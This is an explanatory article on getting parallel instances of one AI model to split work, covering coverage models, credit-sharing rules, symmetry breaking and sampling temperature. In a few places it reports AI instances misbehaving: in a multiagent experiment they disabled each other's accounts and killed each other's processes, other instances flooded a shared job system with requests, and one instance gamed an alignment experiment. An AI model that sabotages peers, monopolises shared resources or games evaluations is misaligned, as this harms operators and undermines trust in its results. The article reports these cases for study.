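# Incentive designs that make many instances of one model divide labor instead of duplicating it

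## What it means for copies of one model to divide labor

A developer can run many copies of one AI model, called instances, on the same problem at the same time. Each instance has its own context, which is the text it has read and written so far, but all of them have the same weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model behaves. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 instances that worked at once on a single question in mathematics. Extra instances help only if they do different work or check work that needs checking, and copies with the same weights and similar contexts tend to make the same choices. Getting them to divide the labor is partly an engineering problem, but researchers in economics and game theory have also long studied how selfish or uninformed searchers spread themselves over the places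 worth searching.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had 16 instances of its model Claude write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. While many separate tests were failing, each instance could pick a different one to fix. Then the instances tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which amounts to one large test. Every instance hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so running 16 instances was no better than running one.

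The instances were all trying to find out why the kernel would not compile. Each bug was an option, meaning something an instance can choose to work on, whether a hypothesis, a subtask or a place to search. Coverage is the total value of the options that at least one instance works on. Duplication occurs when two or more instances work on the same option and one would have been enough. While the team was stuck, it covered only one bug, and fifteen of its sixteen instances were redundant. Carlini fixed this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile a random selection of most of the kernel's files, while the new compiler handled the rest. Different instances then had different files to work on and could fix different bugs in parallel.

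### A model of the problem

Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, study a model that fits this situation. Their motivating example is a group of animals dispersing over patches of food, but the patches could as well be bugs. Each option x has a value f(x). There are k instances, and each commits to one option without knowing what the others have chosen. Copies with the same prompt have nothing to tell them apart, so they all follow a symmetric strategy: a single set of probabilities, in which p(x) is the chance that any given instance picks option x. Such copies can still end up with different choices, because a language model normally draws its output at random, but they all draw from the same distribution. The expected coverage of a symmetric strategy p is

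Cover(p) = Σₓ f(x) · (1 − (1 − p(x))^k)

The chance that one instance does not pick x is 1 − p(x). Raising this to the power k gives the chance that none of the k instances picks x, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one does. Multiplying by f(x) gives the team's expected value from x, and the sum adds these values over all options.

Suppose the kernel had contained sixteen bugs of equal value. If all sixteen instances pick the same one, coverage is one bug. If each picks at random, p(x) is 1/16 for every bug and expected coverage is 16 × (1 − (15/16)^16), or about 10.3 bugs. Assigning one bug to each instance would cover all 16. Collet and Korman prove that the best symmetric strategy always achieves more than 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what a perfect assignment would. Large teams with only as many options as instances come close to that floor. For example, 1,000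 instances choosing at random among 1,000 equal options cover about 632. Random choice does much better when options far outnumber instances. Sixteen instances choosing among 160 equal bugs cover 15.3 on average.

An example with two instances, each choosing between options worth 10 and 5, illustrates the remaining terms. Credit is the score, reward or resources that one instance receives for its part in the joint result. An instance's marginal contribution is the team's result minus the result the team would have had without it. If both instances pick the better option, each has a marginal contribution of zero, because the other would have found the 10 anyway. If they split up, their marginal contributions are 10 and 5. A Nash equilibrium occurs when no instance can raise its own reward by changing its choice alone. If every instance that finds an option receives credit for its full value,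 both instances picking the 10 is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching to the 5. The team then gets 10 when it could have had 15. The price of anarchy is the best achievable team result divided by the result of the worst equilibrium. Here it is 1.5; a value of 1 would mean that even the worst equilibrium matches the best achievable result.

Collet and Korman use a more lenient benchmark, comparing equilibria with the best symmetric strategy, which is the best that instances can do when they cannot coordinate. With values of 10 and 5, each instance following that strategy picks the better option two times in three, and together they collect 11.67 on average. The ratio of that average to the equilibrium value is about 1.17. No rule for sharing credit can close the gap between 11.67 and 15 as long as all instances follow the same probabilities.

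In this simplified model, choices are simultaneous and final, and the values of options add up. Carlini's kernel did not quite fit the last assumption because some pairs of files failed together even though each file worked on its own. Finding those pairs took an additional method.

### How an instance can receive a reward

Credit has an effect only if something responds to it. An instance owns nothing and normally ends when its task does, but rewards can still shape what instances do through training, the prompt and the allocation of computation.

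In reinforcement learning, a training procedure scores a model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. These adjustments change the behavior of every later copy, but the instance that made a successful attempt gains nothing. If the score depends only on what each attempt finds on its own, training pushes the shared weights toward the choices a self-interested searcher would make, whether or not any instance cares about its score. A team can also receive new weights partway through its work. During the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available, so all of them acquired the same new dispositions.

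An operator can instead state a scoring rule in the prompt, such as one that gives an instance points only for bugs that no other instance fixes. The evidence that such statements change behavior is mixed. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that experimental economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. In some conditions the prompt promised money for each correct answer, which had no detectable effect on accuracy. This result may not apply to dividing labor, which depends on what models choose to do, because the experiment measured how well they perform.

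Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four instances of a model play an environmental policy game as an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. In scenarios where polluting was most profitable, models from the Qwen family reached the equilibrium that the payoffs favored in 65 to 90% of cases, but only when the prompt contained the full payoff table and no description of each role's character and motives. With those descriptions, they almost never reached it. The Llama and Mistral models did not reach it even without the descriptions. All four models were small and open, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest current systems.

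Wording can affect a model's choices more than payoffs do. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a voting scenario. The models chose the same option in 4.3% of responses to one version and 68.8% of responses to the other. An operator who relies on a stated scoring rule therefore has to test how the model responds to the rule's exact wording.

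The operator allocates computation by giving more instances, or more running time, to lines of work that produce results and taking them away from the rest. This does not require any response from the instances. For example, OpenAI started groups of agents on several famous open problems and on some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents settled a question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium Prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result to build on. This kind of reward expands a line of work, much as a research funder can expand a promising program without paying any one scientist more. The drawback is that instances concentrated on one line of work are more likely to repeat each other. OpenAI encouraged its groups to explore different approaches, and later passed the most useful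 insights from each group to the others.

### Incentive problems and coordination problems

Instances can crowd onto one option because of an incentive problem or a coordination problem. In an incentive problem, each instance pursues its own credit, which is highest for work that already has enough instances on it. In a coordination problem, the instances share a goal but cannot tell who should do what. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, from miscoordination, in which agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal.

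Carlini's sixteen instances had a coordination problem, since they were all working toward the same compiling kernel and no individual score rewarded them for choosing the same bug. Shared weights make this kind of failure worse. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), a study of models playing games against copies of themselves, found that identical reasoning helps two copies when they should match and hurts them when they should differ. The copies fail to differ because neither has a signal that would break the tie, and knowing that the other player is a copy does not provide one.

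Instances with the same weights can still have conflicting goals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three instances of one model each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, at first without knowing about the others. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' processes. A list of claimed tasks would probably not have prevented this, because each instance already had its own task and success at one meant failure at the others. Communication does not always prevent conflict either. Anthropic also had instances play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The instances could talk to each other, but they all betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered their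 total reward.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which applies ideas from game theory to reinforcement learning, gives two remedies for a bad equilibrium, changing the reward or centralizing the decision. Better optimization does not help, because learners in a bad equilibrium are already doing what their rewards favor. Most designs for dividing labor either change the reward or determine who does what, though some methods in the second group need no central planner.

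| Design | How it works | Problem it mainly addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit-splitting rules | Set what each instance receives when several find the same option | Incentive |
| Marginal-contribution rewards | Pay each instance what the team would have lost without it | Incentive |
| Set rewards | Score a group of training attempts together, for example for containing at least one correct answer | Incentive, and partly coordination |
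| Novelty bonuses | Reward an instance for differing from other instances or earlier attempts | Incentive, and partly coordination |
| Lead agent | One instance splits the task and assigns the parts | Coordination |
| Different starting points | The operator gives each instance a different prompt or different material | Coordination |
| Shared task records | Instances claim a task in a common list before starting on it | Coordination |

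Set rewards and novelty bonuses belong partly to both groups because they can teach a model to vary its choices, which spreads its copies out even when they cannot communicate. But the copies still all choose with the same probabilities. Getting from 11.67 to 15 in the two-option example requires something that differs between instances, such as a number, a separate set of files or an instruction from a lead agent. Assignments work only as long as the instances carry them out instead of pursuing some other score.

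Two of the largest teams of 2026 relied on coordination. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 instances that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One lead agent had instructions to split the problem and assign parts to 999 helpers, and the instances claimed tasks through a shared database. In the other team, OpenAI gave some groups versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that called for a proof and gave other groups versions that called for a disproof.

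### When duplication is useful

Collet and Korman assume that one visitor is enough to collect an option's whole value, and they acknowledge that this may be too strong for foraging animals. It is often too strong for model instances as well, because a capable model can search the right file and still miss the bug. Suppose that each instance working on an option succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. If n instances are already working on option x, which has value f(x), one more adds f(x) · q · (1 − q)^n in expectation. When q is 1/2, the first instance on an option worth 10 adds 5 and the second adds 2.5. The second would add only 2 by opening a new option worth 4, so it is better used repeating the search. If q were 1, repeating the search would add nothing and the new option would add 4. The amount of overlap is right when no instance would add more by moving to another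 option, and it can be considerable when the work is unreliable.

In voting, instances duplicate work on purpose. If each instance answers a question correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of five is right about 84% of the time. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine instances studied how a weak model can help train a stronger one. One of them noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the weak model. Anthropic disqualified this as gaming the experiment, but the same regularity makes voting worth the extra compute.

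Replication and checking are worthwhile where a wrong result would have serious consequences. Anthropic reports that Claude, after finding a new result in work on the Riemann zeta function, had subagents (instances that another instance starts and directs) review the proofs, search for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. In another case, 45 instances looked for security flaws in 15 software projects and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate instance made the final decision on whether each flaw was real and new. Such a check is best treated as a separate option, because the reviewer reads the same proof as its author but adds a reason to believe it.

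All of this depends on errors being at least partly independent, which is hard to achieve with copies of one model. Five instances that share a mistaken assumption will vote for the same wrong answer, and a second search that retraces the first will miss the same bug. Giving the copies different jobs can make their errors less correlated. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a guide to running several instances on programming work, suggests assigning three reviewers to the same code change, one for security, one for performance and one for test coverage. For a bug with an unclear cause, it suggests having five instances investigate different hypotheses and try to disprove each other's, because a single instance tends to stop at the first plausible explanation.

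## Why instances of one model pick the same work

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token from its weights and its context, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Copies with the same prompt have the same probabilities for the next token, and therefore for every longer text, including every plan of what to work on. This means they follow a symmetric strategy. If each copy has an 80% chance of starting a compiler with the parser, any two of them will both start with it 64% of the time.

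A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in principle all instances pick the same option every time. When two instances collide, the failure does not make them choose differently either, because both add the same error message to their contexts and revise their plans in the same way.

### An impossibility result from 1980

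Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models existed. In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that processors arranged in a ring cannot reliably choose a leader if they all run the same deterministic program and have no names. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, retell her argument for a ring of four. Processors on opposite sides of the ring are always in the same state, so if one becomes the leader, the one opposite does too. The lecture notes *Leader Election* give a short proof by induction. All processors start in the same state. In each round they send and receive the same messages and do the same computation, so they remain in the same state as each other no matter how many rounds they run or how much they communicate.

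The result applies to dividing labor because any method that gave each processor a different task would also choose a leader, the processor that got the first task. So if no deterministic method can choose a leader, none can divide the tasks. The weights that instances of a model share correspond to the program, their shared prompt corresponds to the starting state, and temperature 0 makes the program deterministic.

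Only three things can separate such copies: randomness, distinct labels or different information. Labels make the problem easy, because the processor with the highest number can lead. Itai and Rodeh also show how randomness can select a leader. In their simplest method, when *a* candidates remain, each volunteers with probability 1/*a*. A sole volunteer becomes the leader. If several volunteer, only they continue, and if none does, all the candidates try again. On average this takes fewer than three rounds, however large the ring.

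Their method works because every processor learns how many others volunteered. Random draws are much less useful when nobody else can see them. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) trained small control programs, not language models, on a game that two players win only by choosing different actions. Each player drew a random number and showed it to the other, and the higher number ranked first. These players won every game, while players sharing a deterministic program won about half. When the researchers replaced the ranking with unstructured noise inside the network, the teams won none. Teammates can plan around a random number that everyone can see because it serves as a temporary label.

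### Predicting a teammate means simulating oneself

An instance cannot avoid duplicating its teammates' work by predicting their choices if they all reason identically. Suppose instance A expects B to choose the parser, because A would choose it, and so switches to the code generator. B reasons the same way and also switches. If A goes one step further and expects B to switch, A stays with the parser, and so does B. Each extra step of reasoning changes both choices together. Some theorists argue that this matched reasoning lets copies cooperate solely because they are copies.

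Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested this with DivvyBench, an environment in which two instances have ten steps to collect eight targets, such as colored balls. The instances choose at the same time and cannot send messages. In the competitive setting, a target counts only if exactly one instance picks it, so a team that never picks the same target finishes in four steps. In the cooperative setting, a target counts only if both instances pick it at once. Most of the tests used Qwen3.5-35B, an open model.

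At temperature 0, teams with identical prompts never finished a competitive episode. Neither did teams in which one instance was told it was the leader and the other that it was the follower. These labels made the prompts different, so Angluin's proof no longer applied, but neither label was tied to a target. Both instances reasoned about the same scene, chose the same conspicuous ball, collided, and made the same correction.

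Instances that tried to predict their teammate were right about 92% of the time in the cooperative setting, where they hardly needed to predict, but only about 30% of the time in the competitive one. Seeing the teammate's earlier moves did not improve their accuracy. Prediction still raised competitive success from 41% to 73% at temperature 0.7. Even a wrong prediction can lead an instance to leave the popular target, and the two instances do not always make the same switch once random sampling has made their reasoning differ slightly. So the argument that prediction is useless holds strictly only for copies without randomness.

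Combining a label with a rule for using it solved the problem. Yuan and colleagues told each instance to work out whether the targets had to be shared or divided, derive a division for the whole team, and take the part its own label indicated. The table shows the share of competitive episodes that teams with these instructions finished.

| Temperature | No label | Labels "A0" and "A1" | Labels "leader" and "follower" |
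| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.7% | 92.7% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 12.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.0 | 11.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The label was useless on its own, and the instructions nearly so. In practice, numbering the instances is not enough. The prompt also has to specify what instance 7 does differently from instance 8, or lead each instance to work this out.

Giving instances different information also led them to choose different targets. When the researchers reversed the list of targets for one instance, the success rate under ordinary prompting, without the special instructions, rose from 41% to 95% in the competitive setting and fell from 97% to zero in the cooperative one. Each instance had been picking the most conspicuous target in its list, usually the one at the top, which was no longer the same for both. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language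 Models*, observed a similar habit in OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, which often wrote an elaborate rationale and then settled on something arbitrary, such as the first option in a randomly ordered list. Shuffling a task list separately for each instance is therefore an easy way to get copies to choose different tasks, but it also has this effect when they should choose the same one.

A different way of reasoning can have the same effect as a different list. Yuan and colleagues paired two instances with the same weights, one prompted normally and the other told to predict its teammate. The pair finished 97% of competitive episodes, more than two normally prompted instances or two predicting ones. In the cooperative setting, completion fell slightly, from 97% to 89%.

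### Models match better than they differ

DivvyBench gives a team several attempts, but in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* copies of 13 models played about 53,000 single-round games without communication, so they had no chance to recover. The prompt told each instance that the other player was running the same model. A score of +1 meant the best joint outcome, 0 the equilibrium outcome and −1 the worst. In games that rewarded choosing different actions, several open models, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, scored below −0.5, although the same models scored above zero in games that rewarded matching ones. Players who follow the equilibrium in a game that rewards different actions choose at random and score 0, so these copies did worse than they would have by choosing at random.

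The two commercial models in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, stayed above zero even when the game rewarded different choices. This is consistent with the symmetry argument, because the experiment queried the two instances as Player 1 and Player 2, and a capable model may have used those numbers to tell the instances apart. It is unknown whether this would work in a larger team. The researchers left the commercial models out of their games with four to six players because of the cost, and most open models did worse than equilibrium in the team game that penalized crowding.

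In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name something from each of 12 categories, such as a city, a color or a disease. One group only had to give a valid answer, another earned a reward for matching a randomly chosen partner, and a third earned a reward for differing from their partner. They then measured how often two independent respondents gave the same answer.

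With no incentive either way, two copies of a model agreed 58% of the time and two people 14%. When rewarded for matching, copies agreed 72% of the time and people 31%. When rewarded for differing, copies still agreed 27% of the time and people only 4%. Models do respond to the incentive, but they start out so similar that they still agree far more often than people do. Across all pairings of the 16 models, most of which joined two different models, agreement averaged only 8% when differing was rewarded, so much of the difficulty comes from being paired with a copy.

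The models understood the task and could easily list many valid answers in each category. In the third condition, their written reasoning was mostly about finding an obscure answer. That strategy makes sense for one player, but copies looking for an obscure city tend to find the same one. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made it write more about randomizing but lowered agreement by only about two percentage points.

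When rewarded for choosing differently, copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time and copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time. Copies of each of the 16 models agreed significantly more often than people did. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may be better at choosing differently.

### Duplication in larger groups

Anthropic reported similar crowding in August 2026, in experiments much closer to real work than naming a city. Thirty instances of one model started at the same time with the task of building a game together, and 18 of them created a branch, a separate line of changes to the code, named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, multiple instances in multiple runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group had instructions to work together and each create something impressive,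 over half the instances set out to build either a ray tracer, which renders images by following rays of light, or a compiler that could compile itself.

Some of these observations are stronger evidence of wasted work than others. Two stories with the same title may have little else in common. A branch name usually describes what its author is about to do, so the 18 instances were probably all starting on the same piece of the game. The ray tracers and compilers are the clearest case, because the instances chose the same projects even though they could talk to each other, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. This fits Angluin's result, in which identical processors exchange messages without ever becoming different, though real instances do become different as their contexts fill with different text.

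Similar behavior can also do harm when every instance has a separate job. In another experiment, instances had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Requesting more often would have helped an instance if it were the only one doing so, but gave no advantage when they all did it.

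Anthropic expects instances to vary more outside the laboratory, because they will have different histories and will not all be the same model. That is reasonable for assistants working for different users. It applies less to a thousand instances that an operator starts from one prompt, because their contexts are most alike when they choose what to work on.

### Why a higher temperature does little

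The obvious remedy is to raise the temperature so that the copies' random draws differ more. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the formula. If a model assigns probability Q(x) to token x, then at temperature t the software draws it with probability

Q_t(x) = Q(x)^(1/t) / Σ_y Q(y)^(1/t)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens y. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, and higher values flatten them. How much this helps depends on how confident the model was. Suppose a choice between two subtasks comes down to a single token. If the model's probabilities are 99% and 1%, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 91% and 9%, and two copies still agree 83% of the time. If they are 60% and 40%, the copies agree 52% of the time even at temperature 1.

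Real models can be so confident that they give few different answers even at a high temperature. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) gave models a cue word and asked for the first words that came to mind, repeating each request 100 times. At temperature 2, the small models Mistral 7B and Llama 8B averaged 33.8 and 27.5 different first answers, not far from the 38.4 of human respondents. The larger Qwen 32B averaged 2.6. The study compared only three models, each from a different family, so it cannot establish that size caused the difference, but it shows that answers can vary much more in one model than in another at the same temperature.

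A choice of work also seldom depends on one token, because models often reason at length before acting, and temperature affects every word of that reasoning. One instance may write that the game loop should come first because everything depends on it, and another that a playable core is the natural place to start, but both open the same branch. Varied wording is therefore weak evidence that instances will avoid duplicating work. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) found that vocabulary was at least as varied at temperature 1 as at 0 in nearly every comparison, which could be true even if every text made the same point.

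Studies that look at meaning or choices are less encouraging. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found no simple relationship between temperature and how much separate conversations differed in meaning. For some models, runs at temperature 0 differed more than runs at some higher settings, because small differences between runs remain even without random draws. In DivvyBench, instances without labels finished 12.7% of competitive episodes at temperature 0.7 and 11.3% at 1.0. Two instances that picked uniformly at random among the remaining targets would finish within the ten steps about 98% of the time. The model's instances did much worse because they drew from probabilities that heavily favored the same target, partly because their instructions told them to derive a common division.

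Ballestero and colleagues reran their experiment at the lowest and highest temperatures each model allowed. Agreement fell as temperature rose, whether the task rewarded matching or differing, but people were still better at differing than the models at their highest settings. The researchers also had to drop three models because their output became unintelligible at the extremes. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) found nonsensical text at temperatures between 1.1 and 1.3. One wrong token can break a program or proof, so the usable temperature range for such work is probably narrow.

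Changing the context can add variety without that damage. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model reasoned in various languages. Mixing languages at temperature 1.0 produced about as much variety as English alone at 2.0, and raising the temperature as well added more. Giving instances different starting material, as some research teams have done, works on the same principle.

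An operator can also randomize the choice itself rather than the wording. Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Copies that did this agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% when the same models only tried to differ. The remaining agreement arose partly because models are poor at picking uniformly, a problem that an ordinary random number generator does not have. When one copy listed answers and picked at random while the other only tried to differ, agreement fell to 4%, the same rate as for people.

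## Dividing the reward when several instances find the same thing

Scientists choose problems under similar conditions, since a famous problem brings the most recognition but also attracts the most competitors, who may duplicate much of each other's work. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) traces the study of how scientific credit distributes researchers across problems to Charles Peirce's work in 1897. The philosopher Philip Kitcher wrote about the division of cognitive labor in 1990. In a 2011 model by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren, self-interested researchers each pick a project and compete for credit with everyone who picks the same one. If those who succeed split the credit equally, too many researchers usually choose the most attractive projects.

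Kleinberg and Oren found two remedies, both of which look unfair. A funder can pay for some projects out of proportion to their importance, or give some researchers more credit than others for the same work. Someone who runs instances of a model can use both remedies and can also change how the instances share the reward. The full-credit rule gives the full value of an option to every instance that finds it. The equal-split rule divides the value equally among the finders. The sole-finder rule gives an instance the value only if no other instance found the same option.

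### Two instances and two options

Suppose two instances choose at the same time between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0.5. This is the example from the first section with both values divided by ten. The instances are copies with the same prompt, so each picks the better option with the same probability p. The team's expected coverage is

Cover(p) = 1 · (1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.5 · (1 − p²)

In a symmetric equilibrium, either both options give an instance the same expected reward, or both instances choose the same option and its expected reward is at least as high as the other option's. The table gives the expected reward for each option when the other instance picks the better one with probability p.

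| Rule | Pay for the better option | Pay for the other option | Equilibrium p | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full credit | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal split | 1 − 0.5p | 0.25 + 0.25p | 1 | 1 |
| Sole finder | 1 − p | 0.5p | 2/3 | 1.167 |

Under full credit, the better option always gives a higher reward, so both instances choose it. Under equal split, the better option gives an instance 1 if only that instance chooses it and 0.5 if both do. If the other instance chooses the better option with probability p, the expected reward is 1 − 0.5p. The worse option gives 0.5 alone or 0.25 shared, for an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25p. The better option has the higher expected reward for every p below 1, and at p = 1 both options give 0.5. Both instances therefore still choose the better option, so equal splitting does not reduce duplication.

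Under the sole-finder rule, the two options have the same expected reward when 1 − p = 0.5p, which gives p = 2/3. At least one instance then picks the better option with probability 1 − (1/3)² = 8/9, and at least one picks the other with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. Coverage is 8/9 + 0.5 × 5/9, or about 1.167. A planner who assigns each instance a different option gets 1.5.

The sole-finder rule is best for the team, but it gives each instance an average reward of only 1/3, compared with 1/2 under equal split, because it rewards neither instance for an option that both find. People might refuse such terms, but instances cannot. However, a reward that is often zero gives a training procedure less to learn from.

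Equal split does better when the options are closer in value. If the second option is worth 0.6, each instance picks the better one with probability 0.875 under equal split, and coverage is 1.125. Full credit still gives 1, and the sole-finder rule gives 1.225.

Punishing duplication more harshly than the sole-finder rule does reduces coverage. Suppose that, with the original values, two instances that pick the same option each receive a penalty of half its value instead of a reward. Each then chooses the better option only 56% of the time, and coverage falls from 1.167 to 1.148, because both instances avoid the better option too often.

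Kleinberg and Oren's first remedy keeps the equal split but changes the reward for each option. If the operator sets a reward of 0.8 for the option worth 0.5, the two options have the same expected reward at p = 2/3, and coverage rises to 1.167, as under the sole-finder rule. Collet and Korman point out that setting such rewards requires knowing how many players there are. The sole-finder rule does not, because it depends only on how many instances found each option.

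### Equilibria in which instances play different roles

So far, all the instances have chosen with the same probabilities. If they have distinct labels, or choose in turn and can see earlier choices, they can also reach a pure equilibrium, in which each instance makes a definite choice and the choices may differ. The three rules then compare differently.

| Rule | Coverage in the symmetric equilibrium | Coverage in pure equilibria |
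| --- | --- | --- |
| Full credit | 1 | 1 |
| Equal split | 1 | 1 or 1.5 |
| Sole finder | 1.167 | 1.5 |

Under equal split, it is an equilibrium for both instances to take the better option, since each receives 0.5 and would still receive 0.5 by switching. One instance on each option is also an equilibrium, so the rule allows the best outcome but does not guarantee it. Under the sole-finder rule, two instances on the same option receive nothing and either would gain by switching, so the only equilibria have one instance on each option.

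*The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) proves that this holds generally for the sole-finder rule, provided that every instance can choose any option and there are at least as many valuable options as instances. Every pure equilibrium then covers the most valuable options, with one instance on each. When an instance switches options, its reward changes by exactly as much as the team's coverage does. So if instances switch one at a time, each for a higher reward, every switch improves coverage until the team reaches the best assignment. If identical copies switch at the same time, they may all choose the same option again.

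Kleinberg and Oren's second remedy also relies on telling the instances apart. Suppose instance 1 receives nearly all the credit for anything that both instances find. Instance 1 takes the better option, and instance 2 takes the other because it would earn almost nothing from the better one. The team gets 1.5, but the unequal credit works by ranking the instances, much as an assignment would.

### How much a team can lose in equilibrium

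A theorem Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 limits the loss under many credit rules. As Liu, Chong and Pezeshki restate it in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (2016), the theorem requires diminishing returns, meaning that an instance adds no more to a larger team than to a smaller one. Each instance must also receive at least its marginal contribution, and the rewards must not add up to more than the value the team produces. If these conditions hold and extra work never lowers that value, every Nash equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible value, which means the price of anarchy is at most 2.

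When a team covers options, any equilibrium gets at least half the value of the best assignment. No instance in an equilibrium gains by switching to the option that the best assignment would give it, so its current reward is at least the value it would add there. Summed over all instances, the rewards are therefore at least the total value of the options that the best assignment covers and the equilibrium misses. But the rewards sum to at most the value that the equilibrium covers. The equilibrium therefore misses no more value than it covers, so the best assignment is worth at most twice as much.

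Equal split meets both conditions on rewards, because a lone finder receives the full value and the total reward always equals coverage. The sole-finder rule also meets them. The full-credit rule breaks the second condition because it gives every finder the option's full value. The loss then has no fixed limit, and Collet and Korman show that it can be a factor of about k, the number of instances. Suppose 100 instances choose among 100 options whose values fall gradually from 1 to 0.99. Under full credit, they all choose the first option and cover a value of 1, while choosing at random would cover about 63.

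Vetta's theorem also applies when the players are separate systems. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* uses it to prove a price of anarchy of 2 for a game between competing generative AI tools.

 The proof in that 2024 paper consists of checking the same three conditions.

Under equal split, the price of anarchy with N instances is exactly 2 − 1/N, slightly better than 2. Nakajima credits this result to the computer scientist Martin Gairing and proves it again in a few lines. The proof improves on Vetta's by using the fact that an instance that switches to an option others already occupy still receives at least 1/N of that option's value, so switching is worth slightly more than Vetta assumes.

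Eight instances can reach this limit exactly. Suppose one option is worth 8 and many others are worth 1 each. If all eight instances take the large option, each receives 1 and none would gain by leaving, so they are in equilibrium and cover a total value of 8. A planner would leave one instance there and send the other seven to separate small options, covering 15. The ratio is 15/8, which equals 2 − 1/8. The limit also holds for the average result when instances adjust their choices over many rounds, as long as each does about as well as it would have by sticking to its best single choice.

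### When instances cannot all work on the same options

An operator may give instances different files, tools or permissions, so that some options are open to only some instances. The sole-finder rule then no longer guarantees that every pure equilibrium is the best assignment. Suppose instance A can fix either the parser or the code generator, each worth 1, while instance B can fix only the code generator. If A takes the code generator, B gains nothing by joining it, and A gains nothing by moving to the parser. The team then covers a value of 1, although it would cover 2 if A fixed the parser and B fixed the code generator.

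Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems*, calculate how much coverage the worst and best pure equilibria are guaranteed to achieve in such cases. The table gives each rule's guarantees for teams of any size, as shares of the best possible coverage.

| Rule | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal split | 50% | 50% |
| Sole finder | 50% | 100% |
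| Gairing's rule | 63% | 63% |

The last rule, from *Covering Games* (Gairing, 2010), was designed for the best worst case. It pays each finder slightly less than an equal share of a joint find. In a team of up to ten, two finders receive about 42% of the value each, and three receive about 25% each. Gairing proves that no rule based only on the number of finders can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total value in teams of every size.

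Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that equal split is never preferable to the sole-finder rule, because equal split's worst case is no better and its best case is worse. Choosing between the sole-finder rule and Gairing's is harder, because any rule that guarantees 63% in the worst equilibrium can also fall to 63% in the best one. The researchers avoid this trade-off by also telling the instances roughly how valuable the best uncovered option is. With that information, a rule can guarantee 63% in the worst equilibrium and 100% in the best. A shared list of open tasks could supply it.

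### Why the sole-finder rule suits identical copies

Collet and Korman prove a stronger result for copies that share one set of probabilities. The sole-finder rule is the only rule based on the number of finders that always leads to the best coverage any symmetric strategy can achieve, whatever the options are worth.

The first half follows from the coverage formula in the first section. If the k instances become slightly more likely to pick option x, coverage rises at the rate

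∂Cover/∂p(x) = k · f(x) · (1 − p(x))^(k−1)

Now consider one instance that picks x under the sole-finder rule. It receives f(x) if none of the other k − 1 instances picked x, so its expected reward is

f(x) · (1 − p(x))^(k−1)

The first expression is k times the second. In equilibrium, every option that the instances use gives the same expected reward, and no unused option gives more. Shifting a little probability from one option to another therefore cannot raise coverage. Because coverage has diminishing returns in each probability, a strategy that no small shift can improve is the best overall.

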